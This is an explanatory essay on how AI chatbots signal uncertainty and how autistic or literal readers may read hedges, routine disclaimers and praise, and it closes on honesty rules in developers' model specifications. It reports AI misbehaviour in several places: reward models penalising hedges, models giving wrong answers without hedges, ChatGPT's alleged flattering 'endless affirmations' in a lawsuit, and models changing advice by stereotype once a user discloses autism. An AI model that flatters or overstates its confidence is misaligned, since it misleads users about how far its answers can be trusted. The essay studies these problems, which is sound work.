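Zhou and colleagues traced the shortage of hedges to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose between pairs of answers and a reward model learns from those choices how to score answers. The GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 models they tested used more hedges than emphatic phrases before this stage and fewer hedges than emphatic phrases after it.

In the human comparisons, hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of preferred ones. Annotators had a small bias against hedging, and they didn't favour emphatic wording either. But Ulmer and colleagues report that a reward model trained on these comparisons strongly favoured plain wording. Its average scores were 4.03 for plain openings, 0.82 for emphatic ones and −1.86 for hedged ones.

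Newer reward models have the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested how reward models score answers that begin with an expression of uncertainty. It reports that every model it tested significantly preferred direct wrong answers, and that accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty. The paper's method reduced the bias in every model.

Training can also make a model hedge more. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an AI judge rated the answers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older model that describes images. After training on those ratings, the model used "appears to be" and similar phrases 1,252 times on one test, up from 649. But more hedges don't necessarily help readers unless they appear mainly on the claims that are wrong.

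### Hedging in current models

Models still state many wrong answers without a hedge. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions in May 2026. They asked each question once in full and once without a key detail, so that a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on about a third of the incomplete questions, and guessed at the rest.

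The models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge. They did hedge more often when they were wrong (24.7%) than when they were right (11.1%), so hedging was some evidence of whether an answer was right. From the published figures, about 56% of all answers were right, compared with 60% of unhedged answers and 36% of hedged ones. The absence of a hedge therefore justified only about four percentage points more confidence in an answer, while a hedge justified about 20 points less.

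With these models, a reader would lose little by missing the inference from plain wording, but more by overlooking hedges. But Sadi and colleagues instructed the models to answer "accurately and concisely" and kept reasoning to a minimum, which may have discouraged hedging. They also didn't test the strongest commercial models, and they counted answers with "likely" as unhedged.

Plain answers may also be less reliable than emphatic ones, though participants in Zhou and colleagues' study trusted both equally. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) measured how often two models were right when answering from their own knowledge.

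| Wording | Qwen, correct answers | Llama, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| "I am confident" or "certainly" | 79.9% | 70.9% |
| No hedge word | 58.7% | 61.1% |
| "I believe" or "likely" | 41.7% | 51.2% |
| "Not sure" or "possibly" | 28.3% | 30.0% |

These models' wording about their confidence was informative when they included it, but 67% of Qwen's answers had none. A reader who assumed these plain answers were as reliable as its emphatic ones would have overestimated their reliability by 21 percentage points.

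Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, studied 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by asking it the same question repeatedly and checking how often the new answers contradicted that sentence. They then averaged these estimates for each hedging phrase and for sentences with no hedge.

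The models' average confidence differed little between phrases. The ranking of phrases by confidence seemed fairly stable across tasks, but in most of the models Liu and Cohan rechecked, this was largely because unhedged sentences stayed in a similar place. When they left out unhedged sentences, the correlation between Gemini 2.5 Flash's rankings on different tasks fell from 0.86 to 0.39. So a reader who notices whether a claim is hedged, but can't tell "perhaps" from "probably", may still pick up most of the reliable information about confidence in these models' wording.

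Some results show models disclosing their doubts. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026), five models answered questions that had no correct answer and mentioned the underlying problem in 42% to 70% of their wrong answers. Claude did so most often. Some recent models are underconfident on particular tasks. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked models to identify a teenager's answer and say how confident they were. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with an average confidence of 67%, while GPT-4o, from 2024, was right 25% of the time with an average confidence of 86%. This was one narrow task, and the models stated their confidence as a number, so the result may not apply to hedges that models add unprompted.

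Whether readers notice a missing hedge may depend on the language. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that 59% of GPT-4o's confidence expressions in Japanese were hedges, while 80% of those in Mandarin were emphatic. A missing hedge might therefore stand out more to readers of Japanese than to readers of Mandarin.

### The calibration gap

People usually see a model's wording as part of a whole answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how people judge complete explanations. Each of the 301 participants, all in the United States, saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The questions were hard, and the models got only 50% to 63% right.

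The study compared these estimates with each model's internal confidence, which participants couldn't see. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability that GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 assigned to its chosen option. For short trivia answers, it was the probability that GPT-4o assigned to its own answer being true.

Steyvers and colleagues measured calibration by grouping the answers by confidence. In each group, they took the difference between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. If people gave 20 answers an 80% chance of being correct and 12 were correct, the error for that group would be 20 points. The overall error is the average across groups, weighted by group size. The *calibration gap* is how much larger this overall error is for people than for the model.

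| Average calibration error, in percentage points | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's internal confidence | 10.4 | 15.4 | 14.1 |
| People who saw the usual explanations | 26.4 | 29.1 | 16.5 |
| People, when the wording matched the model's confidence | 15.0 | 22.5 | 11.1 |

With the usual explanations, the gap was 16 points for GPT-3.5, 14 for PaLM 2 and only 2 for GPT-4o. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly erred by trusting the models too much. Despite the small gap for GPT-4o, people were not good at telling which of its answers were right. For a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the model's internal confidence was higher for the correct one 78% of the time. People's confidence was higher for the correct one only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The results for the other two models were similar.

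In a second experiment, explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people's confidence rose with each step. But Steyvers and colleagues had assigned these phrases regardless of the model's confidence. To estimate the effect of matching the phrase to the model's confidence, they later selected only the results where the two happened to match.

As the table shows, people were better calibrated in those cases. They were also better at telling right answers from wrong ones, at 65% to 69%. Steyvers and colleagues chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence that gave the best results, which makes these figures look somewhat better. But for GPT-3.5, the average error across all the cut-offs they tried was still lower, at 20.3 points compared with 26.4 for the usual explanations.

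Better calibration didn't lead to better decisions. Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate when the wording matched the model's confidence. They could recognise that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to correct it. The same warning would be more useful to someone planning a museum visit, who could call the museum to check.

These phrases state doubt explicitly, so literal readers should be able to use them. The study doesn't report results for autistic participants, and it can't show whether people overrated the usual explanations because they inferred confidence or because they took the answers at face value.

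People were also more confident in answers with long explanations (a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5) than in answers with short ones (about 34 words). The longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Literal readers might be less affected, because an explanation's length isn't a claim about its reliability. But a long explanation also contains more reasons, and a literal reader who accepts each one may be just as convinced. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites earlier research in which people trusted explanations that misrepresented a model's reasoning as much as they trusted genuine ones, at least when they saw each on its own.

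### Routine disclaimers

Readers can't use a disclaimer that appears on every answer to decide which answers to doubt. Of the 100 museum claims, 74 are true, so if all of them came with "You may want to double-check this", a reader who knows that the line is routine should still give each claim a 74% chance of being true. A reader who takes it as a specific warning and drops to 50% would be 24 points too low on average, and would waste time checking claims that the model had good evidence for.

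A literal reader who misses the hint would therefore lose nothing, but one who is strict about conventional meanings might make this mistake every time.

"This chatbot can make mistakes" is less likely to mislead either of them. It literally describes the chatbot in general, and most readers will probably take it that way. A new user can learn from it not to assume that every unhedged claim is true, but it can't replace a hedge on a particular claim.

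There is little direct evidence on how people interpret routine disclaimers, or on how often models add them regardless of need. The closest result from Sadi and colleagues concerns safety warnings. They asked the five models 50 questions, such as why nobody should mix bleach and ammonia, sometimes adding that the user was a physician or a researcher. The models were no less likely to warn these supposed experts. This suggests that some caveats don't depend much on the reader, but a safety warning is different from an expression of doubt.

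Routine disclaimers could also make real warnings less effective, because the two may use the same words. A reader who has learned to skip "You may want to double-check this" will probably skip it even when the answer does need checking.

### Praise taken as sincere

Conventional praise such as "That's a brilliant idea" can mislead literal readers because it states a strong judgement but may be mere politeness. A reader who believes it will think too highly of the idea, and may also think that the model has evaluated it. Hedges pose the opposite problem, because the reader has to infer a warning that is barely stated.

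Checking whether each sentence is true should catch misleading praise more easily than a missed hedge, because the misleading part is in the words themselves. A developer could still overlook it by treating praise as a harmless courtesy. Autistic children had trouble explaining white lies, but that doesn't show how autistic adults interpret praise from a chatbot.

In *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT convinced user he could 'bend time,' leading to psychosis*, Steakin (2025) reports for ABC News on a lawsuit involving praise from ChatGPT. Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old Wisconsin man on the autism spectrum with no previous diagnosis of mental illness, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The suit alleges that ChatGPT caused delusions and manic episodes that put him in hospital for more than 60 days.

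According to Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint* (2025), ChatGPT gave Irwin "endless affirmations" that he had discovered a theory that would let people travel faster than light. Olson (2025) writes in *ChatGPT Is Just Too Dangerous for Teenagers* that ChatGPT called the theory one of the "most robust… systems ever proposed".

These allegations don't show that literal reading caused the harm. According to the complaint, Irwin used ChatGPT effectively for two years, and a dramatic change in its behaviour in 2025 was to blame. Repeated, detailed praise can also persuade people who would dismiss a single polite compliment. Olson notes that Irwin's suit was one of seven filed against OpenAI within a week, all alleging that the company had released dangerously manipulative technology.

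## Stating confidence outright, and what autistic chatbot users report

Irwin's lawsuit concerns one person, and his lawyers wrote it to win. Three studies include accounts from more autistic chatbot users. Many of these users like chatbots because the answers seem clear and they can ask direct questions without causing offense. But none of the studies covered how these users interpret hedges.

### Why autistic workers preferred a chatbot

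In *It’s the only thing I can trust*, Jang, Moharana and colleagues (2024) had 11 autistic workers bring questions about their own problems at work to Paprika, a chatbot running on GPT-4, and Pepper, a graduate student pretending to be a chatbot. Each participant talked to Paprika twice and Pepper twice, for up to ten minutes each time, and rated every conversation on scales from 1 to 7.

Nine of the 11 participants preferred GPT-4. On average, they rated it 5.75 for helpfulness and the student 4.2. For dependability, the ratings were 5.55 and 4.4. Most of the gap in dependability came from the last five participants, for whom Jang and colleagues had matched the length and speed of GPT-4's answers to the student's. Among the first six, the ratings were 5.55 and 5.09, a difference that was not statistically significant.

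All 11 participants said they struggled to get clear enough information at work. One said that when she asked for specifics, colleagues thought she needed "more hand-holding", but she just needed "better descriptions". Nine liked how GPT-4 organised its answers, often as lists or steps. Four liked its conversational tone, including polite openings such as "Certainly!", and one of them called it "awfully earnest".

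A clear answer can still rest on a guess. GPT-4 tended to assume details that participants hadn't given and answer immediately, while the student often asked for those details first. Seven participants found the student's questions an obstacle. But four noticed GPT-4's assumptions without needing a hedge to alert them, and said the assumptions made them less confident that its advice applied to them.

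Jang and colleagues then showed the conversations to a counsellor who coaches neurodivergent job-seekers. She had no reservations about the student's answers. She thought much of GPT-4's advice was good but some was vague or too optimistic. For example, GPT-4 told one person to be approachable, which an autistic reader might not know how to do. It also advised people on asking a supervisor for accommodations without preparing them for a refusal.

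Participants found GPT-4 more dependable, while the expert had more doubts about it. Of the three studies, this one comes closest to showing misplaced trust, but one counsellor's opinion doesn't show which advice would have worked. The study also had no non-autistic group, and the mostly non-autistic participants in other studies, such as Steyvers and colleagues', trusted AI answers too much as well.

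The participant quoted in the paper's title, who called the chatbot "the only thing I can trust", was explaining that not every company is inclusive. She was comparing the chatbot with her workplace and wasn't claiming that its answers were always right.

### What autistic users post online

For *Exploring Large Language Models Through a Neurodivergent Lens* (2024), Carik, Ping and colleagues collected 55,831 posts, comments and replies about AI, written between November 2022 and January 2024 in 61 Reddit communities. They narrowed their analysis to autism, ADHD, social anxiety and dyslexia, and read 1,653 entries closely. They paraphrased the entries they quoted to protect people's privacy.

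About a third of the autism entries were about communicating with other people. One user called ChatGPT a "Human to Autist" translator. Another wanted an app to explain what people mean when their sentences are unclear, and another had built a tool that rewrites instructions from work to remove or point out hidden meanings. Someone else was relieved that ChatGPT didn't misunderstand their direct questions, although this doesn't show how well the user understood ChatGPT.

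These people know they have trouble with implied meaning, and they use chatbots to explain it. If a chatbot only hints that its explanation may be wrong, they have to interpret that hint too.

False information was the most common worry in the autism entries, but only about 2% of those entries mentioned it. One user warned others to check anything an AI tells them about autism. More users may have been misled than reported it, because people who believe a false answer don't know to complain.

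Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, analysed a larger and more recent set of 3,984 posts about autism and ChatGPT from Reddit, X and Tumblr. They had GPT-4o-mini filter out irrelevant posts, and two researchers checked a sample of 162. One researcher then did the initial coding. The study lists the kinds of benefit and risk that autistic users described, but doesn't estimate how common each is.

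One user enjoyed not having to hide their autistic traits, since an AI "won't get offended if I reply too matter-of-factly". Others warned that ChatGPT is "coded to agree with you" and is a bad way to get a diagnosis. Ma and colleagues comment that when ChatGPT doesn't push back, users "prone to literal interpretation" may take speculation as fact. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how literally users read its answers. The users they quote on this point were sceptical of ChatGPT, so they are poor examples of people believing it too readily.

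Another post better illustrates a strong belief based on a chatbot's answer. A user had ChatGPT write a questionnaire based on the diagnostic criteria for autism, and said it helped to confirm "without a shadow of a doubt" that they were autistic. Ma and colleagues count this among the benefits. The user may well be right, but a chatbot's questionnaire can't justify that much certainty. The quotation doesn't show whether ChatGPT included a warning that the user missed.

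### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment comparing what autistic readers believe after reading AI answers with and without hedges.

The closest published comment is in *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (2026), which suggests that the more a model uses words such as "maybe", the less useful it may be for autistic people who want to learn about social situations. But the study evaluated ChatGPT's answers to social stories and did not examine how autistic people read them. Deleting "maybe" could also make matters worse by turning an uncertain answer into a plain assertion.

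A model that plays an autistic reader can't fill the gap, even if people find it convincing. In *NeuroBridge*, Haroon, Toumanios and colleagues (2025) had 12 non-autistic people chat with a simulated character who took language literally, and most of them thought it portrayed autism accurately.

In a simple experiment, autistic and non-autistic participants would see the same claim as a plain assertion, with "might", with "I'm not sure, but", or with "about 60% likely", and estimate the chance that it was true. If literal reading is the problem, the groups should differ most when they have to infer the doubt, and hardly at all when they see the percentage. If they differed just as much with the percentage, the cause would have to be something else, such as how much they trust chatbots.

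### What accessibility guidance covers

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes the main international standards for accessible websites. Its advice on literal language, the *Cognitive Accessibility Design Pattern*, is written from the point of view of a reader who doesn't want "unexplained, implied or ambiguous information". That seems to rule out hinting at doubt with "You may want to double-check this".

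However, the advice that follows is only about figurative language and jokes. One example is replacing "experiencing cold feet" with a literal description of anxiety. The pattern doesn't cover uncertainty or confidence. A chatbot could follow all of it and still write "Last entry is at 4 p.m." based on a guess, because that sentence is literal and concrete.

The pattern suggests starting where misunderstanding matters most, such as in instructions, error messages and anything that may affect the reader's rights or wellbeing. Chatbot developers could start by stating confidence in the same places.

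The guidance is also optional. *Making Content Usable for People with Cognitive and Learning Disabilities* (W3C, 2021) covers a wide range of needs, but W3C describes it as a supplement to the formal accessibility guidelines. A website can meet those guidelines without following it.

W3C's *Clear language*, a draft for the next version of the formal guidelines, lists ten provisions, including "Non-literal language explained" and "No unnecessary words". None of their titles mentions uncertainty, and an editor who applied the rule about unnecessary words too strictly might delete hedges such as "might". The section on what users need is still blank, so W3C could use it to say that readers need to know which claims are doubtful.

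### Putting a number beside the word

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, gives its uncertainty words fixed meanings. "Very likely", for example, means a probability above 90%. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested how the public reads these words in 24 countries and 17 languages.

People generally took the IPCC's probability words to mean something closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. One test sentence said it was "very likely" that heat waves and heavy rain would continue to become more frequent. According to Fordham University, only a small minority took this to mean more than 90%, and the vast majority put it at around 70%. When the researchers added numbers beside the words, people's interpretations moved closer to the IPCC's and became more similar across languages. For the most extreme words, the share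 of people who read them as intended doubled.

A small share of readers can double and still be a minority, so putting a number in the same sentence doesn't guarantee that readers will adopt it. The study also measured agreement with the IPCC's definitions, not whether people made better decisions. It is still good evidence that numbers make readers' interpretations more alike, which would help anyone whose reading of "likely" is unusual.

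Budescu (2016) later suggested that the IPCC let its authors narrow the range when they have the evidence. If "likely" normally meant 60% to 85%, they could write "Likely (65%-75%)". A chatbot could do the same with "It might be at 4 p.m. (50–70% likely)". The width of the range would show how rough the estimate is.

A number can only fix part of a reader's error, however. If *r* is the probability the reader gives a claim, *m* is the probability the model gives it, and *t* is the share of such claims that are true, then:

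*r* − *t* = (*r* − *m*) + (*m* − *t*)

The first bracket is the reader's misunderstanding of the model, and the second is the model's own error. Putting a number beside the word can reduce the misunderstanding to zero, but it doesn't change the model's error. In the example of the 100 museum claims, half of the "might" claims were true. Suppose the model gave each of them a 60% chance.

| How the reader interprets "might" | Error with "might" alone | Error with "might (60% likely)" |
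|---|---|---|
| 15% | 35 points too low | 10 points too high |
| 40% | 10 points too low | 10 points too high |
| 90%, because they ignore the hedge | 40 points too high | 10 points too high |

The number most helps the reader who ignores hedges and the reader who takes "might" to mean almost never. It doesn't help the reader in the middle row, whose estimate goes from 10 points too low to 10 points too high. If the model's numbers were much worse than this, that reader would be better off without them. This is a real possibility, because Terranova and colleagues found that models' stated numbers were less well calibrated than their verbal hedges.

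### A rewritten answer

Stating where a claim comes from gives readers some protection against a bad number. Suppose the chatbot in the museum example had found the Monday closure on the museum's website, but the time of last entry only in an old visitor's review. It could have written:

> The museum does not open on Mondays. I am about 95% sure of this, because I found it on the museum's website. On other days, last entry is probably at 4 p.m. I am about 60% sure of this, because I found it only in a visitor's review from 2024. I have not checked the hours for public holidays. If you plan to arrive after 3 p.m., I suggest calling the museum first.

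Each claim now has its own percentage, and advice on whom to call and when replaces the vague "You may want to double-check this." A reader who distrusts the 60% can decide for themselves how much to trust an old review.

The line about public holidays covers something the original didn't mention. A reader who assumed the chatbot had checked everything relevant would have been wrong, and no hedge would have corrected that assumption.

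An experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) supports giving this kind of detail. Its 210 participants read messages from a "Worker" who had been told to place a puzzle piece, and rated from 0 to 100 whether the Worker had placed it correctly. The Worker was right only 36% of the time on these puzzles. The last column of the table shows how much higher participants rated correct moves than wrong ones.

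| Type of message | How confident it seemed (0 to 100) | Correct moves rated higher by |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 85.5 | −0.1 points |
| Described in more detail | 85.7 | 16.8 points |
| Hedged | 58.5 | 27.7 points |
| "Self-hedged" | 56.6 | 8.8 points |

The detailed messages seemed just as confident as the generic ones, but people who read them were much better at telling correct from incorrect. The hedged messages helped even more. The "self-hedged" messages seemed as doubtful as the hedged ones but were far less useful, so sounding unsure isn't enough. The self-hedged condition was exploratory and had only 42 participants, and a puzzle move is easier to describe than the evidence for a medical claim. Still, readers can use a description of what the writer did without inferring the writer's attitude.

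### What explicit confidence costs

Percentages can suggest more precision than a model has. "About 60%" looks like a measurement even if the model has no better grounds for it than for 50% or 70%. Many organisations prefer words for this reason. A range is more honest. A small set of levels, such as 50%, 75% and 95%, is too, as long as the developer has checked how often claims at each level are true.

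A model might also misreport its source for a claim. If the claim is false, readers would then have a false reason to believe it, which is probably worse than having no reason.

Warren and colleagues cite older research in which percentages helped people decide when to trust an AI system, but also studies in which people found them hard to interpret or act on. W3C's draft includes a provision called "Numerical alternatives available", presumably for readers who find numbers difficult. "About six in ten claims like this are right" may be easier to understand than "60%", and advice such as "Call the museum first" avoids numbers altogether.

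The rewritten answer is also about three times as long as the original, at 71 words compared with 23. Three of Jang and colleagues' participants sometimes found GPT-4's longer answers overwhelming, although two of the three still preferred to have the detail. But explicit answers don't have to be long:

> I'm 95% sure the museum is closed on Mondays, based on its website. I'm 60% sure last entry is at 4 p.m. on other days, based on one 2024 review. I haven't checked the holiday hours. I suggest calling before a late visit.

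This contains almost everything in the longer version and is only three words longer than the original. But some people will find the clipped style harder to read, especially if they have difficulty with language.

Another way to save space is to state a rule once, such as "I am at least 95% sure of anything I don't mark as uncertain." Literal readers would then know what a missing hedge means. But they would have to remember the rule, and the model's answers would have to follow it. The models that Sadi and colleagues tested gave three-quarters of their wrong answers without a hedge, so the rule would have been false for those models.

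Explicit doubt may also upset some readers, since autistic adults in Wilson and Bishop's research scored higher on intolerance of uncertainty. It's unclear whether "60% sure" is more distressing than "might". The number makes the doubt harder to overlook, but the reader doesn't have to wonder what the writer meant. Telling people how to resolve the doubt should help in either case.

### A default, a setting or a response to a diagnosis

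A developer could give everyone explicit confidence statements, offer them as a setting, or provide them only to users who say they are autistic.

Making explicit confidence statements the default would reach people who don't know they need them. Someone who doesn't realize that "You may want to double-check this" is a warning has no reason to look for a setting that makes warnings clearer. A default would also help non-autistic people who read literally or interpret "might" unusually. But everyone would have to read the extra text, and some might use the chatbot less. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people were less willing to use the system after "I'm not sure" than after "It's not clear".

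Current defaults may also not be neutral. *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* (2026) argues that training on people's preferences builds the majority's social norms into models and penalises other ways of communicating. If most raters pick up hints easily, their ratings won't reflect that other readers miss them.

A setting lets people choose how much detail they want. Users can already get something similar by asking, and OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec allowed percentages on request, but asking takes skill and effort. Carik and colleagues found autistic users who had trouble writing prompts that got the answers they wanted. One said their mind went blank when asked questions, and had rewritten a popular prompt to stop ChatGPT from asking them. A chatbot that interviewed new users about their preferences would have been a poor fit for this person.

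Combining the two is probably best. By default, a chatbot would state any important doubt in plain words, writing "I'm not sure of this" instead of "might", which adds very little length. Users who wanted percentages, sources and a list of unchecked points could turn them on. Neither part depends on knowing a user's diagnosis.

### What happens when users disclose autism

Current evidence suggests that adapting answers to a reader's diagnosis could remove signals of uncertainty that the reader needs. Gupta and Buryi (2026), in *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context*, gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 profiles of users with autism, ADHD, dyslexia, or both autism and ADHD. The models used words such as "maybe", "perhaps", "might" and "could" about twice per answer without a profile, but less than once in every two answers with one.

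This could be an improvement when the wording only softens advice, as in changing "You could start with the easiest task" to "Start with the easiest task." But changing "Last entry might be at 4 p.m." to "Last entry is at 4 p.m." removes the only sign of doubt. Gupta and Buryi counted the words without checking whether they marked real uncertainty, and most of their prompts asked for advice or explanations rather than isolated facts. The profiles also included communication preferences, so the diagnosis alone may not have caused the change.

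When Gupta and Buryi added instructions to give structured, step-by-step answers, the answers were 22% longer on average than those without a profile, with more headings and more detail per step. Gupta and Buryi did not instruct the models to state their confidence.

Disclosing autism can also change what a model recommends. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) started with 12 common stereotypes about autistic people, such as that they are introverted or uninterested in romance. For each, they created 120 requests for advice on a choice between two options. In one, a tired worker asks whether to join colleagues for drinks or go home and rest. Six models answered each request with and without a statement that the user was autistic. The study collected 345,000 answers, including those from a check on how the models responded to the stereotypical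 traits themselves.

Disclosing autism significantly changed the advice in 36 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype. The largest change was in advice about social invitations, which Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended declining 74.4% of the time when the user disclosed autism and 15.5% when they didn't. Across the six models, disclosure made this advice about 2.4 times as likely on average. Most of the models also became more likely to advise autistic users to avoid confrontations, stick with familiar choices and stay home instead of going on a date.

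All six models are old, so the figures may not apply to current ones. The pattern also doesn't fit stereotyping perfectly. Wohn and colleagues compared the effect of saying "I am autistic" with that of stating the stereotypical trait directly, such as "I have poor social skills". If models simply assumed that autistic users had these traits, the two statements should have had the largest effects on the same requests. But the average correlations between their effects were low, from 0.01 to 0.33 depending on the model. Some models may have become more cautious in general.

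The 11 autistic adults whom Wohn and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether this caution was bad. One was furious that a model had discouraged an autistic user from asking someone out. Another appreciated the cautious advice and didn't want to be "pushed into something that would lead to burnout". They also disagreed about the wording. Several liked that answers to autistic users were more specific, and one wanted advice to be "more direct, straightforward". Another found one answer so cold that he asked whether it was meant for Spock, the unemotional *Star Trek* character.

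Some participants viewed a recommendation more favorably after reading the model's reasons for it. One had assumed the reasoning was condescending, but found it was about the user's comfort. Reasons can therefore make advice more persuasive even when the model would have advised a non-autistic person differently. A user would need to see both answers to notice the difference, and one participant recommended asking every question with and without mentioning autism.

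Most participants would still tell a chatbot that they were autistic if they wanted personal advice. Several preferred to describe relevant traits instead of giving a diagnosis, and some wanted a menu where they could enter their own information. Wohn and colleagues recommend that disclosure be voluntary, specific and easy to undo, and that users know how it affects the answers. But describing traits doesn't entirely avoid the problem. The advice differed significantly in 64 of 72 combinations when Wohn and colleagues compared users who stated a stereotypical trait with users who stated its opposite.

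Someone who only wants clearer wording doesn't need to disclose either. They can ask, "For each claim, tell me how sure you are and what you haven't checked." This describes the answer they want without revealing anything about themselves, so it gives the model less basis for changing its advice about the drinks.

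## Whether honesty concerns the sentence, the intention or the reader's belief

A model can write "might" because its evidence is weak, and a literal reader can still have no doubts afterwards. Whether the answer was honest depends on the standard. By a *sentence standard*, an answer is honest if every sentence in it is true, or at least if the writer believes it. An *intention standard* also requires that the writer not try to give the reader a false belief. A *belief standard* requires the reader to end up with an accurate belief, including about how likely a claim is to be true.

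The museum reply meets the sentence standard, because last entry might be at 4 p.m. It meets the intention standard if the closing line was meant to warn people. It fails the belief standard for a reader who misses the warning.

### Lying and misleading

Philosophers have mostly argued about speakers who want to deceive. According to a review of Jennifer Saul's 2012 book *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said*, Saul defines lying as saying something you believe to be false while taking yourself to be vouching for its truth. The definition excludes slips of the tongue and figures of speech such as irony. A liar doesn't have to hope that anyone will believe the lie. In one example, a witness denies having seen a murder even though everyone knows from CCTV footage that he saw it.

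A person who misleads without lying says something true. President Clinton's statement about Monica Lewinsky, "There is no improper relationship", was true if the relationship had already ended, but it suggested that there had never been one.

Saul argues in *Just go ahead and lie* (2012) that misleading is no better than lying if everything else is equal, although many people think it is less bad. In one of Saul's cases, a dying woman asks a doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw him in good health yesterday but knows that he has since been killed. "He's fine" would be a lie, while "I saw him yesterday and he was fine" would only be misleading. But the doctor has the same aim either way, and the woman ends up with the same false belief. Rees goes further in *Better lie!* (2014) and argues that misleading is generally worse, because a misleader relies on people to believe what they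 hear, as a liar does, but also takes advantage of their willingness to work out what a speaker means.

Webber (2013), in *Liar!*, defends the traditional view by arguing that lying damages a speaker's credibility more than misleading does. People can still trust a misleader to assert only what the misleader believes. If the dying woman knew that her doctor misled patients but never lied to them, she could ask, "Is he alive now?" and rely on a direct answer. A chatbot user who wonders what "might" means can likewise ask how likely the claim is, but a reader who misses the hint has no reason to ask.

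Webber places "bullshit" between lying and misleading. Bullshitters don't assert anything they believe to be false, but people can't trust them to believe their own assertions. The term may best describe a chatbot that is guessing when it writes "Last entry is at 4 p.m."

Literal readers complicate all of these positions. A literal listener who hears "I saw him yesterday and he was fine" learns only that he was fine yesterday. It is harder to deceive such listeners by implication, but also harder to warn them that way. When a model hints at doubt, most people may form an accurate belief while the literal reader forms a false one. Nobody in that case is trying to deceive anyone, so ranking lies against misleading truths doesn't settle whether the model did anything wrong.

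### What the developers' rules require

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. OpenAI's closest equivalent is its *Model Spec* (2025). Both companies have more than one kind of rule.

| Rule | Standard it sets | Reader it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: sincerely assert only what Claude believes to be true | Sentence | None |
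| Anthropic: never try to create false impressions, including through "misleading implicature" | Intention | The user, as Claude imagines them |
| Anthropic: avoid conveying more or less confidence than Claude has | Arguably belief | Not specified |
| OpenAI: don't make intentionally untrue statements or deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding | Intention | The user, as the model imagines them |
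| OpenAI: be forthright about confidence, especially where a "reasonable user" might be surprised | Partly belief | A reasonable user |
| OpenAI: communicate uncertainty when it would, or should, influence what the user does | Partly belief | The actual user ("would") and a sensible one ("should") |

Anthropic's ban on misleading implicature is unusually explicit, and it rules out the doctor's "I saw him yesterday and he was fine". But it applies only when Claude *tries* to create a false impression. Askell and colleagues also define deception as an attempt to create false beliefs that someone hasn't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening. A well-meant hint that a literal reader misses isn't deception by that definition. They describe avoiding deception and manipulation as probably the most important parts of honesty, so Anthropic's strongest honesty rules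 are about what Claude is trying to do.

It is also hard to say what a language model "tries" to do. Training on people's preferences can discourage hedges and so leave readers overconfident, even though neither the model nor anyone at the company intended to mislead them.

Anthropic's rule on calibration also begins with what Claude "tries" to do, but its later clause about conveying confidence doesn't mention trying. That makes the clause more useful to literal readers, though how useful depends on what "conveying" means. If it refers to what a reader takes from the answer, a model that is 60% sure and writes "might" conveys too much confidence to someone who ignores the word, and too little to someone who takes it to mean 15%. If it refers to what the wording normally expresses, the model has followed the rule in both cases. Askell and colleagues don't choose between these interpretations.

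Other passages differ in what they assume about the reader. Claude can explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the context makes clear that the answer is about the practice, and the user can always ask. This assumes the reader picks up on context. But a persuasive essay, or anything else Claude writes that isn't its own view, is exempt from honesty rules only if both sides *know* it isn't Claude's view. If the same test applied to tarot, it would matter whether a particular user had missed the context.

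Some of Anthropic's rules should help literal readers whatever "conveying" means. Claude isn't supposed to tell even white lies, such as claiming to love a disappointing gift, so its praise should be safe to take at face value. It also isn't supposed to give deliberately vague answers to placate people or avoid controversy. However, in the passages on honesty and harm, Anthropic mentions vulnerable users only under harm, where it wants Claude to take more care in consumer products because vulnerable people may be using them. Under honesty, it doesn't discuss readers who understand an answer differently from most people.

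OpenAI's rules have different levels of authority. Only an explicit instruction can override "Do not lie", but "Express uncertainty" is a guideline, so context alone can override it. This could help literal readers if a model uses clearer wording after they mention trouble with hints, or hurt them if it drops its hedges because they seem to want quick answers. The restriction on percentages is firmer, since only an explicit request lifts it.

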